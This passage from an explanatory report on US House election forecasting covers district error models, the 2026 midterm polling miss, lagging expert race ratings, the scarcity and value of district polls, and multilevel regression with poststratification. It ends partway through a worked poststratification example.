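Last, ωᵢₜ is the surprise in one district in one year. It follows a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. Texas's 22nd district shows why the fatter tails are needed. Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader, regularly won it by 35 points or more. In 2006 he resigned after an indictment, too late for the party to put another name on the ballot, and a Democrat beat the Republican write-in candidate by more than 8 points. In a normal distribution, a miss five times the typical size happens about once in 1.7 million tries. In a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which is within the researchers'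 estimated range, it happens about once in 130. The t distribution also puts more results very close to the prediction, so the model can be precise about ordinary races while allowing for a few very large misses.

### Sixty-one impossible results

The researchers tested both models on 10,778 House contests between 1954 and 2020, each time leaving out the election they were predicting. For every contest, each model gave a range that should contain the result 99.99% of the time. The researchers also tested 95% ranges for the vote in the median district, which decides control of the House, in each of 27 elections.

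| Test | Misses expected | Standard model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| District results outside the 99.99% range | about 1 | 61 | 1 |
| Median-district results outside the 95% range | about 1.4 | 20 | 0 |

Twelve of the 61 came in one year, 1958. A forecaster using the standard model would have called all twelve practically impossible that autumn.

The second row of the table shows a more serious problem for forecasting control of the House. The standard model's ranges for the median district were wrong in about three-quarters of elections because the model could not account for all the districts moving together. The new model missed none of the 27, but that is a little less impressive than it looks. A perfectly calibrated model would miss none about a quarter of the time, and so would many models whose ranges were somewhat too wide.

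A third test measured how well each model identified close races in advance, regardless of who would win them. Each model estimated the chance that the Democrat would get between 45% and 55% of the vote, a margin of 10 points or less. The new model's probabilities were well calibrated. The standard model identified close races poorly, and its errors grew as the probability rose. Ebanks and colleagues conclude that it failed worst in competitive elections.

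Some of the tests predicted an election partly from later years' data, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The tests also leave out the first election after each redistricting, and nine states voted in new districts in 2026. But these limits apply to both models, so they can't easily explain a gap of 61 to 1.

### How large the national swing is

The national swing had a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 points of vote share in an evenly divided district. That was 5.6 times the standard deviation of the lasting district effect, which was 0.036, or about 0.9 points.

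Ebanks and colleagues overstate the importance of national events when they infer that these matter more than five times as much as all the individual district campaigns put together, because their ratio of 5.6 leaves out campaign events such as DeLay's resignation. The 0.036 measures only quirks that last from one election to the next. A scandal or a hopeless nominee in a single year counts as a surprise, and the scale of those surprises was between about 0.13 and 0.35, depending on the period, which is roughly the size of the national swing.

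The ratio shows that modeling races one at a time misses a large source of uncertainty. A district's history, candidates and local polls are little help in predicting a swing that hasn't happened before, unless the forecaster also looks at other districts and at national polls. The effect is modest in any single race, where the new model's ranges were about 1.4 times as wide as the standard model's. For national quantities, such as the vote in the median district, they were about five times as wide.

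Suppose Republicans hold 40 seats and expect 56% of the vote in each, just enough for FairVote to call them safe. If the national swing and the local surprises each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and both follow a normal distribution for simplicity, the Democrats have about a 20% chance in each seat. They should win about 8 of the 40 on average, but no particular year is likely to look like the average:

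| National swing | Seats Republicans should expect to lose |
|---|---|
| 5 points to Republicans | 1 |
| None | 5 |
| 5 points to Democrats | 17 |
| 10 points to Democrats | 32 |

If the 40 results were independent, Republicans would lose half of the seats about once in 50,000 elections. With a shared swing, the chance is about 12%. A forecaster who treated the races as independent could give the right probability for every seat and still greatly underestimate the chance of losing half of them.

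A forecaster can estimate the national swing, the largest unknown that many under-polled races share, without polling the district. The district's lasting quirks are worth less than a point on average. The model's remaining task is to find one-year surprises, which requires evidence about the particular candidates and voters.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Democrats had officially won 260 House seats by 4 December, after a recount gave them a last Minnesota race (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). No party had won that many since Democrats took 267 in 1990. Two Louisiana seats go to a runoff on 12 December, so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262 seats, 45 to 47 more than the 215 they won in 2024.

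Almost nobody had predicted this. In September Brookings argued that the race-by-race analysts were too cautious and that Democrats would gain 25 to 30 seats, when the "smart money" was on about 17. It based its forecast on earlier elections this century, in which opposition parties with a similar late-summer lead in the generic ballot had gained 31 to 63 seats. It expected a smaller gain in 2026 because so few evenly divided districts were left, and it ruled out a gain of 50.

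Forecasts made closer to the vote were mostly lower. Two weeks before the election, Erin Covey, the top House analyst at the Cook Political Report, predicted that Democrats would gain a net 10 to 20 seats, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026). Kondik thought Democrats would come close to, and might pass, the 235 seats they won in 2018 (*The House*, Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2026). Call the Map's statistical *House forecast* (2026) had a median of 235 Democratic seats.

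| Date | Forecaster | Democratic seats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Brookings | 240–245 |
| 19 October | Cook Political Report | 225–235 |
| 20 October | Sabato's Crystal Ball | close to 235 |
| 31 October | Call the Map | 235 (80% range: 212–261) |
| 3 November | Result | 260–262 |

(The first two rows add the predicted gain to the 215 seats of 2024.)

*Adding districts to the equation*, Mills's column from early September, quotes Charlie Cook, founder of the Cook Political Report, as suggesting that Republicans could lose 25 to 35 House seats. That estimate was at least 10 seats too low, but it was closer than the Report's later forecast.

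The Democrats, who won, were also surprised. When early results from Indiana showed them with wide leads, aides at the party's House campaign committee thought their data tracker was glitching, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *House Democrats Were Totally Surprised by Election* (2026).

Call the Map deserves some credit because its 49-seat range included 260, though only just. If races were independent, even 100 evenly balanced ones would give an 80% range only about 13 seats wide, so the model must have allowed for a large error shared across races. A drawback of the wide range was that it left Republicans a 17% chance of keeping the House, when several other forecasters gave them less than 10%.

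If every favorite on Call the Map's list had won, Democrats would have had 233 seats. They therefore won at least 27 seats where the model favored the Republican. Few or no misses went the other way, which is the pattern a shared error produces.

Comparing forecasters would not have exposed the problem, because forecasters who rely on the same national polls and the same past votes will agree whether they are right or wrong. On the day of the vote, ten forecasters disagreed about the favorite in only 12 House races (Arrieta-Kenna, 2026, *12 House Races That Forecasters See Going Different Ways*). A week later, *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported more than a dozen House seats that Democrats won although none of the ten had favored them.

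### How many written-off seats fell

Analysts' September lists of safe or likely seats allow a rough estimate of how many Republicans went on to lose. Brookings put the Republicans' cushion in those 381 to 395 seats at seven or eight. If that means their lead over the Democrats, about 194 seats on the shortest list and 201 on the longest were safe or likely Republican. Republicans will end up with 175 seats at most, so they must have lost at least 19 of the seats on the shortest list, or at least 26 on the longest.

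Six weeks later, the raters had accounted for part of this. Kondik's 20 October ratings had 200 seats at least leaning Republican, and Republicans lost at least 25 of them. These misses are less serious, since a "Leans" rating means the other party could still win.

In the count available just after the election, Republicans had not won any district that Trump carried by less than 11 points in 2024, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *Few Republican Seats Were Safe* (2026). A few exceptions may have turned up since, because the last races to be called are usually the narrowest.

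Some arithmetic shows how well this fits a shared swing. Democrats had about 57.2% of the two-party House vote nationally in the early December count. Allowing for Trump's national lead of 1.5 points in 2024, a district he carried by 11 leans Republican by (11 − 1.5) / 2 = 4.75 points of vote share. Subtracting that from 57.2% leaves the Democrat with about 52.5%. The break-even point is a district that Trump carried by about 16 points, or about 14 if a Republican incumbent has the 1.1-point advantage that FairVote estimates. (Uncontested seats distort the national vote a little, so these are rough figures.)

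If anything, the order was more regular than expected. With a typical error of 8 points of margin, a Republican incumbent in a district that Trump carried by 8 should have had about a one-in-four chance of surviving, but no such incumbent had survived in that early count.

### Three upsets

#### North Carolina's 9th

Richard Ojeda, a Democrat, won a North Carolina House district that Trump had carried by 16 points. He beat Richard Hudson, the Republican incumbent, who ran the national committee that works to elect House Republicans. Late in the campaign, the Cook Political Report still rated the seat "solid Republican", according to the Washington Examiner's *North Carolina Democratic underdog hopes a blue wave can take down House*. The one poll cited in that article had Hudson only 4 points ahead, at 46% to 42%, but it was easy to discount because a Democratic super PAC had released it in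 a memo asking for more money.

Even without polls of this seat, a forecaster could have been less sure of it. With Democrats at 54% of the national vote, as ElectIt expected, the same arithmetic gives Hudson a lead of about 9 points and Ojeda about a 14% chance of winning, which is too high to call the seat solid. At 57.2%, Hudson's expected lead falls to about 2 points and Ojeda's chance rises to 39%.

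Mills had suggested in September, with 1994 in mind, that the 9th district and the neglected 3rd might be competitive. In 1994, a Republican wave changed North Carolina's House delegation from eight Democrats and four Republicans to four Democrats and eight Republicans. Mills was working on a campaign in the state that year and did not expect it.

#### Nevada's 2nd

Kondik moved this seat from Likely to Leans Republican two weeks before the vote, noting that Trump had carried it by a low double-digit margin and that David Flippo was a weak Republican nominee. Flippo was accused of exaggerating his military record and filed financial disclosures late, according to ABC News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026).

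Flippo's troubles may well have driven away voters, but the Democrat would probably have won anyway. If Trump's margin was 12 points, the national vote alone would have given the Democrat a lead of about 4 points in an open seat.

Kondik doubted that this seat, or others like it, would ever be rated Toss-up, but also wrote that if Democrats gained more than expected, seats like these would probably be part of the reason. The rating was wrong about the winner, but Kondik correctly described what a larger swing would do.

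#### Colorado's 5th

This district includes Colorado Springs, a longtime conservative stronghold with several military bases. ABC News attributes the Democratic win there to young families moving in, veterans uneasy about Trump and the Iran war, and a moderate candidate, the former Army captain Jessica Killin. These explanations are plausible, but when the same party wins two dozen such seats on one night, local causes can't be the main reason for most of the wins. They better explain why one district moved further than a similar one.

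Polls could not replace good ratings, because pollsters tended to survey races already rated competitive. North Carolina's 1st District, which Kondik rated a Toss-up until October, had several public polls from the Democratic side and at least one from the Republican challenger.

### Why expert ratings lag

Ratings moved toward Democrats in batches. In June the handicapper Inside Elections shifted 11 House races toward them, and Roll Call's *Rating changes* (2026) called this "another month, and another batch" of changes that helped Democrats. Roll Call published seven more changes toward Democrats in late August. On 20 October Kondik listed 28 changes and moved close to half of the remaining Toss-ups to Leans Democratic.

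If a rating reflects everything known about a race, its next change should be as likely to help one party as the other. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that the raters were slow to react. It isn't proof, because the news also kept getting worse for Republicans, and raters who responded promptly each month would have produced a run too. But FiftyPlusOne found that early Toss-ups in the previous five midterms ended up favoring the party out of power, which makes a delayed reaction the better explanation.

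Ratings are likely to lag a national swing because raters judge one race at a time. Brookings argues that they anchor on a district's partisan balance, its incumbent and the quality of the candidates, and discount the national mood. A swing then affects a rating only when a local sign of it appears, such as a poll or a sudden ad purchase. Nobody is paying for polls in a district everyone considers safe, so the sign comes late or never. Kondik tried to correct for this with his October changes, which he wrote reflected overall trends more than developments in particular races.

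Rating categories also hide gradual movement. A Republican with an expected lead of 16 points has about a 2% chance of losing if the typical error is 8 points. If a national swing cuts the lead to 12, the chance rises to about 7%, but many raters would not change the seat's rating. Across 30 such seats, expected Republican losses would triple, from less than one seat to two.

Raters also have a sensible reason to wait. Kondik notes that Democrats in 2020 and Republicans in 2022 both did worse than the Crystal Ball had expected. A rater who had moved dozens of seats because of the national mood in either year would have regretted it.

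Still, lag can explain only part of the miss in 2026. Morris reports that the race raters did worse than Morris's own FiftyPlusOne model over the whole campaign. But by the end of October, Call the Map's model, which updated as new data arrived, forecast 235 seats, the same as Kondik, and both were at least 25 too low. By then the larger problem was that polls had understated the Democrats' lead in the national vote.

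### Did past votes fail as a guide?

Seats considered safe can still change hands. Democrats won districts that Trump had carried by 15 and 16 points. According to Curran (2026), in *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*, they also beat Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican first elected in 2004, who conceded after a recount.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. Past votes predicted very well the order in which seats would fall, but they could not predict how many would fall. An 8-point swing flips the seats that a 5-point swing would, plus the next most vulnerable ones. Forecasters can therefore identify the competitive races in advance only if they allow for error in their forecast of the national vote.

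By FiftyPlusOne's and ElectIt's estimates, Democrats needed about 52% of the two-party vote to win 218 seats. They got about 57.2% and 260 seats, or roughly eight more seats for each extra point of vote share. A forecaster who might be wrong by 3 points in either direction would therefore need to add about 25 seats on each side of the expected boundary, making the list about as long as the longest September list.

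A longer list takes more work, and in most years nearly all of the extra seats will turn out to be safe. In midterms the forecaster can save some of that work by adding mainly seats held by the president's party. That party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Civil War except those of 1934, 1998 and 2002, according to Brookings, and the president was popular in all three years. Trump's approval in September 2026 was in the middle to high thirties, so there was little doubt that the swing would be against Republicans.

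Past votes and the national swing are not enough to predict the winner when they point to a close race. In Texas's 23rd, an open seat that Trump carried by 15 points, they imply a Democratic lead of about 1 point, nearly a toss-up. The Democrat, Katy Padilla Stout, won by 8. Her opponent, Brandon Herrera, was a gun enthusiast with a YouTube channel and a history of caustic remarks, and the district is majority Hispanic. Either fact could account for the other 7 points, as could ordinary error. Only evidence about opinion in the district, collected before the vote, could have distinguished among these explanations.

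## Polls: where they are missing, how far they err and what one more adds

A district poll is the most direct evidence a forecaster can have about a race like Texas's 23rd. In July 2026, only ten of the 435 House districts had enough polls for FiftyPlusOne to publish an average, which requires three polls from at least two pollsters.

### How many polls each race gets

Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Where are all the polls?*, counted the public polls conducted in the first half of October. They found 31 polls of individual House races, compared with a high of 166 in 2010, and 66 polls of Senate races. The ten most competitive Senate races, which the Cook Political Report had rated Lean or Toss Up at some point, averaged 4.7 polls each.

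The September lists left 40 to 54 House seats in doubt. Even if all 31 House polls were in those seats, they averaged only roughly 0.6 to 0.8 polls each, at most a sixth of the Senate figure.

Senate polls were scarce too outside the ten competitive races, which accounted for about 47 of the 66 polls. The other 19 covered just nine of the remaining 25 races. In 2014, pollsters had surveyed 34 of 36 Senate races by the same point in October. Nobody had published an October poll of South Carolina, where a Democrat went on to win, and nobody had polled West Virginia or Wyoming during the campaign.

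Political Wire's *Why Aren't We Polling the House* (2024) quotes a National Journal report that strategists complained of finding plenty of presidential polls but little public data on the races that would decide control of the House.

### Why pollsters avoid districts

House districts get few polls mainly because a district poll costs about as much as a statewide one but interests far fewer readers. A poll's precision depends on how many people it interviews and hardly at all on the area's population, so a pollster needs as many interviews for one House district as for all of Texas.

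Finding district residents to poll is also harder. According to National Review, phone area codes don't follow district lines, so pollsters have to spend time and money checking that each person on their list lives in the district. Wake Up To Politics' *The real problem with polls* estimates that a phone poll may need 50 calls to get one respondent. At that rate, 500 interviews take 25,000 calls.

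News organizations have little reason to pay for polls. Semafor's *Why there are fewer polls this election* puts the price of a poll at five figures and questions why anyone would spend that much on a number that will become one input to someone else's average. *To Build Trust in Polling We Must Consider Institutional Constraints*, from AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, adds that district polling is useful only in the few competitive seats. That advice is reasonable when everyone knows which seats are competitive, but it worked badly in 2026, when Democrats won many seats that nobody had listed as competitive.

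Good polls have also become more expensive. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that this has reduced their number relative to cheap "opt-in" polls, which let people volunteer online, and has left some places without reliable data. Opt-in polls attract fake respondents, both bots and people answering for money, and these especially distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. An opt-in poll may therefore be least reliable in a heavily Hispanic district, where forecasting from past votes is also hardest.

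### Polls from campaigns

Campaigns and their allies fill part of the gap. Partisan groups produced a majority of House polls in 2024, and Good Morning America called this unavoidable because campaigns are usually the only ones with both the interest and the money. In 2026, Democratic-aligned pollsters alone accounted for 56% of House polls released by mid-September, up from an average of 24% over the previous four elections, according to Wyhof-Rudnick (2026), in *Why does every poll seem to show a tossup now?*

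FiftyPlusOne estimates from House and Senate polls since 1998 that these polls overstate support for the sponsor's side by about 2 points. A campaign can produce this bias with genuine polls by choosing which ones to release. If a poll's lead has a typical sampling error of 6 points and a campaign conducts two polls and publishes the better one, the published lead will be 3.4 points too favorable on average.

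Campaigns don't always want to publish their most favorable poll, though. In 2018, *The New York Times* and Siena College polled dozens of House districts, and Wyhof-Rudnick found that donations rose most where the Democrat was just short of winning. Campaigns then began releasing more polls that showed close races. In 2026, 77% of Democratic-aligned polls showed a race within 5 points, in districts of every partisan lean. A forecaster learns little from another tied poll if campaigns release mostly tied polls.

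The number of partisan polls may be more informative than their results. A party releases more of them when it is doing well, and Democrats had sponsored 81% of the partisan House polls by mid-September, a larger share than in 2018, which was a good year for them. National Journal's *Flood of internal polls cloud race for the House* (2026) described Democratic polls as some of the only sources of information on districts that had drawn little attention a month earlier.

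FiftyPlusOne shifts a sponsored poll about 2 points against the sponsor's party and gives it roughly half the normal weight. In North Carolina's 9th, the shift would have turned the Democratic group's finding of a 4-point Republican lead into a lead of about 6. The Democrat won, so the correction would have made the forecast worse. The rule is still sensible, because a forecaster can't know in advance which way the other polls will be wrong.

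### Sampling error and shared error

Sampling error comes from interviewing some voters and not others. If a poll interviews n people at random and a share p of them back the Democrat, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

In a two-way race, the standard error of the margin between the candidates is twice that of either candidate's share, because each vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. With 600 interviews in an even race, the standard error is 2 points for the share and 4.1 for the margin. The "margin of error" that pollsters publish is a 95% range for the share, which in this example is about plus or minus 4 points. The same range for the margin between the candidates is about plus or minus 8 points.

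Halving a poll's sampling error takes four times as many interviews. Weighting usually increases the error, because a poll that counts some people more than others contains less information than its sample size suggests. A weighted poll of 450 people might be as precise as a perfectly random sample of 280, which gives a standard error of 6 points on the margin between two candidates.

Averaging many polls removes most of the sampling error but not the errors pollsters share, which come mainly from who answers, how pollsters weight the answers and whom they expect to vote.

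College graduates are more likely than other people to take surveys, according to Pew Research Center. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a poll's respondents but only 40% of voters. If 60% of graduates and 45% of everyone else back the Democrat, the raw result is 54%. Weighting each group to its actual share of voters gives the correct figure, 51%.

Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble the rest of their group. If the non-graduates in the sample are 48% Democratic while non-graduates in general are 45%, the weighted result is 52.8%, and the Democrat's lead is 3.6 points too large. Every pollster who reaches the same kind of non-graduate and uses the same weights will make this mistake.

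Pollsters also have to guess who will vote. Dimock notes that people are bad at predicting their own behavior and tend to report what they hope to do. Most pollsters therefore use a likely-voter model, which selects or weights respondents by their stated plans, their interest in the election and often whether they voted before.

Published margins of error cover only sampling error. Gelman and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, which found that state polls for president, senator and governor had errors about twice as large as their stated margins implied. The variances of independent errors add, so if the total error is twice the sampling error, about three-quarters of the variance comes from something other than sampling. Some of this is specific to one pollster or one race and will average out, so we can't tell from the study how much is shared.

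The most direct way to measure shared error is to compare all the polls in an election with the results. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* calculation that polls had favored one party or the other by an average of 2 points over the past 14 election cycles. The error was largest in 2020, when polls overestimated Democrats by 4.7 points. It was under 1 point in the midterms of 2018 and 2022, so a forecaster who looked only at recent midterms would have expected a small shared error in 2026.

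### The 2026 miss

Democrats beat their final polling averages by an average of 3.5 points in 2026, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). The typical miss since 1998 was about 2.8 points in either direction. By this measure, 2026 was the fourth-worst year, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016.

| Type of poll | Average understatement of Democrats |
|---|---|
| Senate races | 3.3 points |
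| House races | 3.3 points |
| Governor races | 3.2 points |
| Generic ballot | about 5 points |

The error in the last row, about 5 points, reduced the accuracy of House forecasts the most because it affected every district without polls. The average error was smaller in races that had their own polls.

Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, ranks the midterm polling miss as worse than the one in 2016. Rothschild uses the national House vote, where the final Silver Bulletin average had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points and early counts pointed to a lead of about 13. Morris averages over many separate races as well as the generic ballot, so the two rankings don't really conflict.

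Keeter (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in Pew's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, finding that the polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Keeter compared polling averages with results in 27 races for senator and governor. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) reports that, in the first version of the analysis, Democrats beat their polling average by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races, and by about 4 points overall. In Pennsylvania's governor race, however, polls overstated the Democrat's lead by less than 3 points.

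Some races with many polls still had large polling errors. Based on early counts, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports errors of more than 9 points in the closely watched Senate races in Texas and Georgia, compared with 7 points in thinly polled South Carolina.

Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five organizations in six toss-up Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.1 points for *The New York Times* and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. A few races from a single election can't reliably rank pollsters or forecasters, but the gap suggests that a second poll is worth more if its pollster uses different methods from the first.

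### Turnout models or non-response

Analysts agree more on the size of the miss than on its cause. *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) sets out two theories. Under the non-response theory, voters were more Democratic than poll respondents of the same age, race and education. Under the turnout theory, pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote.

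Morris argues that the explanation is turnout, using a poll run with the survey firm Verasight. The poll weighted all adults so that their recalled 2024 vote matched Trump's 1.5-point win. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had won by 5.2 points. The Voter Poll, a large survey of actual voters, also found that the 2026 electorate had backed Harris by about 5 points. The Verasight poll was close on vote switching too. Of the 2024 Trump voters who were definitely voting, 9% backed a Democrat for the House, compared with 7% in The Voter Poll.

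The table shows how much turnout alone could matter. It holds each group's House vote at its level in The Voter Poll and changes only the mix of people who vote. The 8% share for people who skipped 2024 is an assumption.

| Vote in 2024 | Democratic lead in the group | Share of voters if turnout matches 2024 | Share of voters if Harris's voters turn out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | −84 | 46.75% | 43.5% |
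| Harris | +95 | 45.25% | 48.5% |
| Did not vote | +46 | 8% | 8% |
| **Democratic lead overall** | | **7.4 points** | **13.2 points** |

Nobody in this example changes their mind, but the Democrats' lead differs by almost 6 points, which is about the size of the generic ballot's error. A pollster who expected the 2024 electorate to return would have been badly wrong even with a perfect sample. Morris found that the likely-voter models relying most on past voting seemed to be the furthest off.

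This is decent evidence, but it comes mainly from one poll, which was more accurate than most polls in finding a final 12-point Democratic lead. It can't show that other pollsters also reached the right people. Morris also knew the result before deciding that "definitely" voting was the best test of who would vote. Both surveys depend on what people say about their 2024 vote, which may not be true.

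In *Total Recall Bias*, Kersting had warned about this last problem before the election. Some people who voted for Trump in 2024 and later turned against him no longer admit that they voted for him. A pollster who weights the sample to match the 2024 result then gives extra weight to those who do admit it, while the others remain in the sample, recorded as something other than Trump voters. The poll ends up with too many Trump voters, and Kersting estimated that this understated Democrats by 1 to 2 points.

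Pollsters adopted this kind of weighting to stop underestimating Trump. Rothschild cites a Pew analysis finding that nearly 70% of national polls weighted on party or past vote in 2024, and asks whether it helped cause the new miss. It could have contributed, but an effect of 1 or 2 points is much smaller than a 5-point miss. Morris and Nir still defend weighting by past vote.

Simple non-response is a less plausible explanation, since Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys in 2026. It could explain the miss only if the polls missed a particular kind of Democratic voter, such as people who rarely vote and ignore pollsters. Pew considered it too early to determine the cause. Turnout models probably account for most of the miss, and weighting for some of the rest.

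If the error came from turnout, it should have been largest where many new or infrequent voters took part, because these voters strongly favored Democrats, according to Morris and Nir. A forecaster could then adjust some districts without polls more than others instead of shifting them all equally.

### What one more poll adds

Suppose a forecast of a district's margin, made without district polls, has a standard deviation of error of 8 points. Each poll has a sampling error of 6, and all polls share an error of 3. (A shared error of 3 fits the historical record, since average misses of 2 to 2.8 points imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 to 3.5.)

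With k polls, the sampling error averages down and the shared error stays, so the variance of the polling average is 3² + 6²/k. If the forecast's error is independent of the polls', the best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, and the remaining error is

1 / √(1/8² + 1/(3² + 6²/k))

| District polls | Remaining error | Reduction from the latest poll |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 points | |
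| 1 | 5.14 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 3.21 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 2.81 | |

The first poll cuts the error by 2.86 points, about 80 times as much as the eleventh, which cuts it by 0.036. Even a campaign's poll is valuable when it is the only one. If giving it half weight means doubling its sampling variance, it cuts the error from 8 points to about 6.0, once the forecaster has corrected its average bias. That reduction is more than twice the reduction from a district's second independent poll.

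FiftyPlusOne's model follows the same pattern. Its now-cast can differ from a district's polling average by about 2 points when there is one poll, but by only a third of a point when there are about five.

The independence assumption slightly overstates how much the first poll helps, because a forecast that already uses the generic ballot will share some of the district polls' error. If the full 3 points of shared polling error are also part of the forecast's 8-point error, the first poll cuts the error to 5.5 points rather than 5.1, and unlimited polls can't get it below 3.

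### Which race to poll next

To choose a race, a pollster needs to consider how close it is as well as how much a poll would reduce the error.

The Brier score provides a way to combine the two. If a candidate's chance of winning is p, the forecaster's expected score is p(1 − p). A poll will move that chance to some new value p′. The expected improvement in the score works out as

value of a poll = average of (p′ − p)²

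The value of a poll therefore depends on how far it could move the forecast probability. In an even race with no polls, the first one typically moves the expected margin by about 6 points and raises the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 88%. If the race already has ten polls, an eleventh typically moves the margin by half a point and raises the leader's chance to only 56%.

The table shows how much one more poll should improve the forecast on average, in thousandths of a Brier point, using the same error sizes as before. The lead is the forecaster's current estimate, based partly on any polls so far.

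| Current expected lead | No polls yet | 1 poll | 5 polls | 10 polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100 | 45 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 points | 82 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 points | 46 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 16 points | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A first poll of a race with an expected lead of 8 points is about as useful as a second poll of a dead-even race. With an expected lead of 14 points, a first poll is as useful as a sixth poll of a dead-even race. The next poll should therefore go to the closest unpolled race, and every race with an expected lead of up to about 8 points should get one poll before any race gets a second.

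Pollsters do nearly the opposite in Senate races. In the first half of October, they conducted an average of 4.7 polls in each of ten contests and none in 16 of the other 25. Many of those 16 were probably too safe to be worth polling. But the calculation supports at least one poll in a race where the favorite leads by 10 or 12 points, and the House had dozens of such races.

An eleventh poll of a famous race is close to a waste of money for someone trying to predict the most winners. A news outlet that wants readers will value races differently, and it may be right that its audience would rather have that poll.

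### The limit that shared error sets

One objection to adding polls is that the polls of 2026 were wrong in nearly every state, and more polls would have been wrong too. In the example, even unlimited polls leave an error of 2.8 points. If a race looks exactly even after a hundred polls, either candidate is equally likely to win. The predicted number of seats can also be far off, no matter how many districts are polled.

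This is a good argument against trusting a large polling average too much. It is a poor argument against polling new districts, as the effect of different shared errors shows:

| Shared error | Reduction from the first poll | Reduction from the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.20 points | 0.08 points |
| 3 points | 2.86 | 0.04 |
| 6 points | 2.18 | 0.01 |

A larger shared error makes every poll less useful, but the eleventh poll loses far more of its value than the first. With a shared error of 6 points, as large as the sampling error, the first poll still removes over a quarter of the forecast's error, while the eleventh removes almost none. A larger shared error therefore strengthens the case for spreading polls across more districts.

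Shared error also varies by place. FiftyPlusOne's simulations include separate errors for the nation, the chamber, the region and the state, and for groups of House districts with similar populations. The polls could be about right in the Southwest and far off in the Midwest, or wrong mainly in heavily Hispanic seats. Two polls in very different districts therefore share fewer of these errors than two polls in the same district, which share all of them.

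The value of a first poll depends most on the forecast it is added to. If a better model could predict an unpolled district's margin with an error of 5 points instead of 8, the first poll would reduce the error by only 1 point, to 4.0. Without any new polls, that model would be slightly more accurate than the weaker forecast with one poll added, and it would cover every district.

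## Estimating opinion where there are few polls

Forecasters have two main ways to estimate opinion in a district that nobody has surveyed. They can infer it from the survey answers of similar voters elsewhere, using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), or from polls of other districts, as FiftyPlusOne's now-cast does.

### How MRP works

Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little set out the method in *Poststratification into Many Categories Using Hierarchical Logistic Regression* (1997). It deals with the small local samples that even a very large national survey produces. If 30,000 interviews were spread evenly over 435 House districts, each district would have 69, and a poll of 69 people has a standard error of about 12 points on the margin.

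MRP uses all 30,000 interviews to estimate how each type of person votes, then weights those estimates by how many people of each type live in each district.

#### The regression

In simplified form, the model for one person is

P(votes Democratic) = logit⁻¹(β₀ + a + b + c + d)

where β₀ is a national starting point, a, b and c are adjustments for the person's age, education and race, and d is an adjustment for the district. The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

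The model is "multilevel" because the district adjustments have an equation of their own:

d = γ × (district's past Democratic vote) + u

γ measures how much past votes matter, and u is whatever is peculiar to the district. The modeler assumes u averages zero across districts and uses the survey to help estimate its standard deviation. If the survey reached nobody in a district, the best guess for u is zero, so the estimate depends only on the district's past vote and the mix of people who live there.

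#### Pulling small groups toward the average

Where there are some interviews, the model compromises between what those people said and what the general pattern predicts. The weight on a group's own answers is roughly

w = n / (n + s² / σ²)

where n is the number of interviews in the group, s² is the variance of individual answers, and σ² is the variance of the true differences between groups that the pattern doesn't explain.

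If a vote for the Democrat counts as 100 and a vote for the Republican as 0, s² is 2,500 in an evenly divided group. Suppose groups typically differ from the pattern by 5 points, so σ² is 25 and the ratio is 100. A group with 25 interviews gets a weight of 0.2, and one with 900 interviews gets 0.9. If 60% of a group's respondents back the Democrat but the pattern predicts 48%, the estimate is 50.4% with 25 interviews and 58.8% with 900.

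Partial pooling allows for some differences between groups, while full pooling ignores them. In *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024) use full pooling for states with few polls. Their model treats political opinion like a contagion that spreads among voters, and estimating the rate of spread requires polls. They therefore combine the safe Democratic states into a "Blue superstate" and the safe Republican ones into a "Red superstate", with a single forecast for each. This is reasonable when nobody doubts who will win those states, but it could not identify an upset in any one of them.

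#### Weighting by census counts

The last step, poststratification, multiplies the estimated support in each group by the number of people in it:

district estimate = Σ(N × p) / ΣN

where N is the size of a group and p is its estimated Democratic support. The census gives the number of adults, but an election forecast needs the number of voters, so the modeler also has to estimate turnout. Here is an invented district with only three groups:

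| Group | Adults | Turnout | Voters | Democratic support | Democratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 200,000 | 65% | 130,000 | 54% | 70,200 |
| Non-graduates under 50 | 180,000 | 30% | 54,000 | 58% | 31,320 |
| Non-graduates 50 and over | 220,000 | 60% | 132,000 | 42% | 55,440 |
| **Total** | **600,000** | | **316,000** | | **156,960** |

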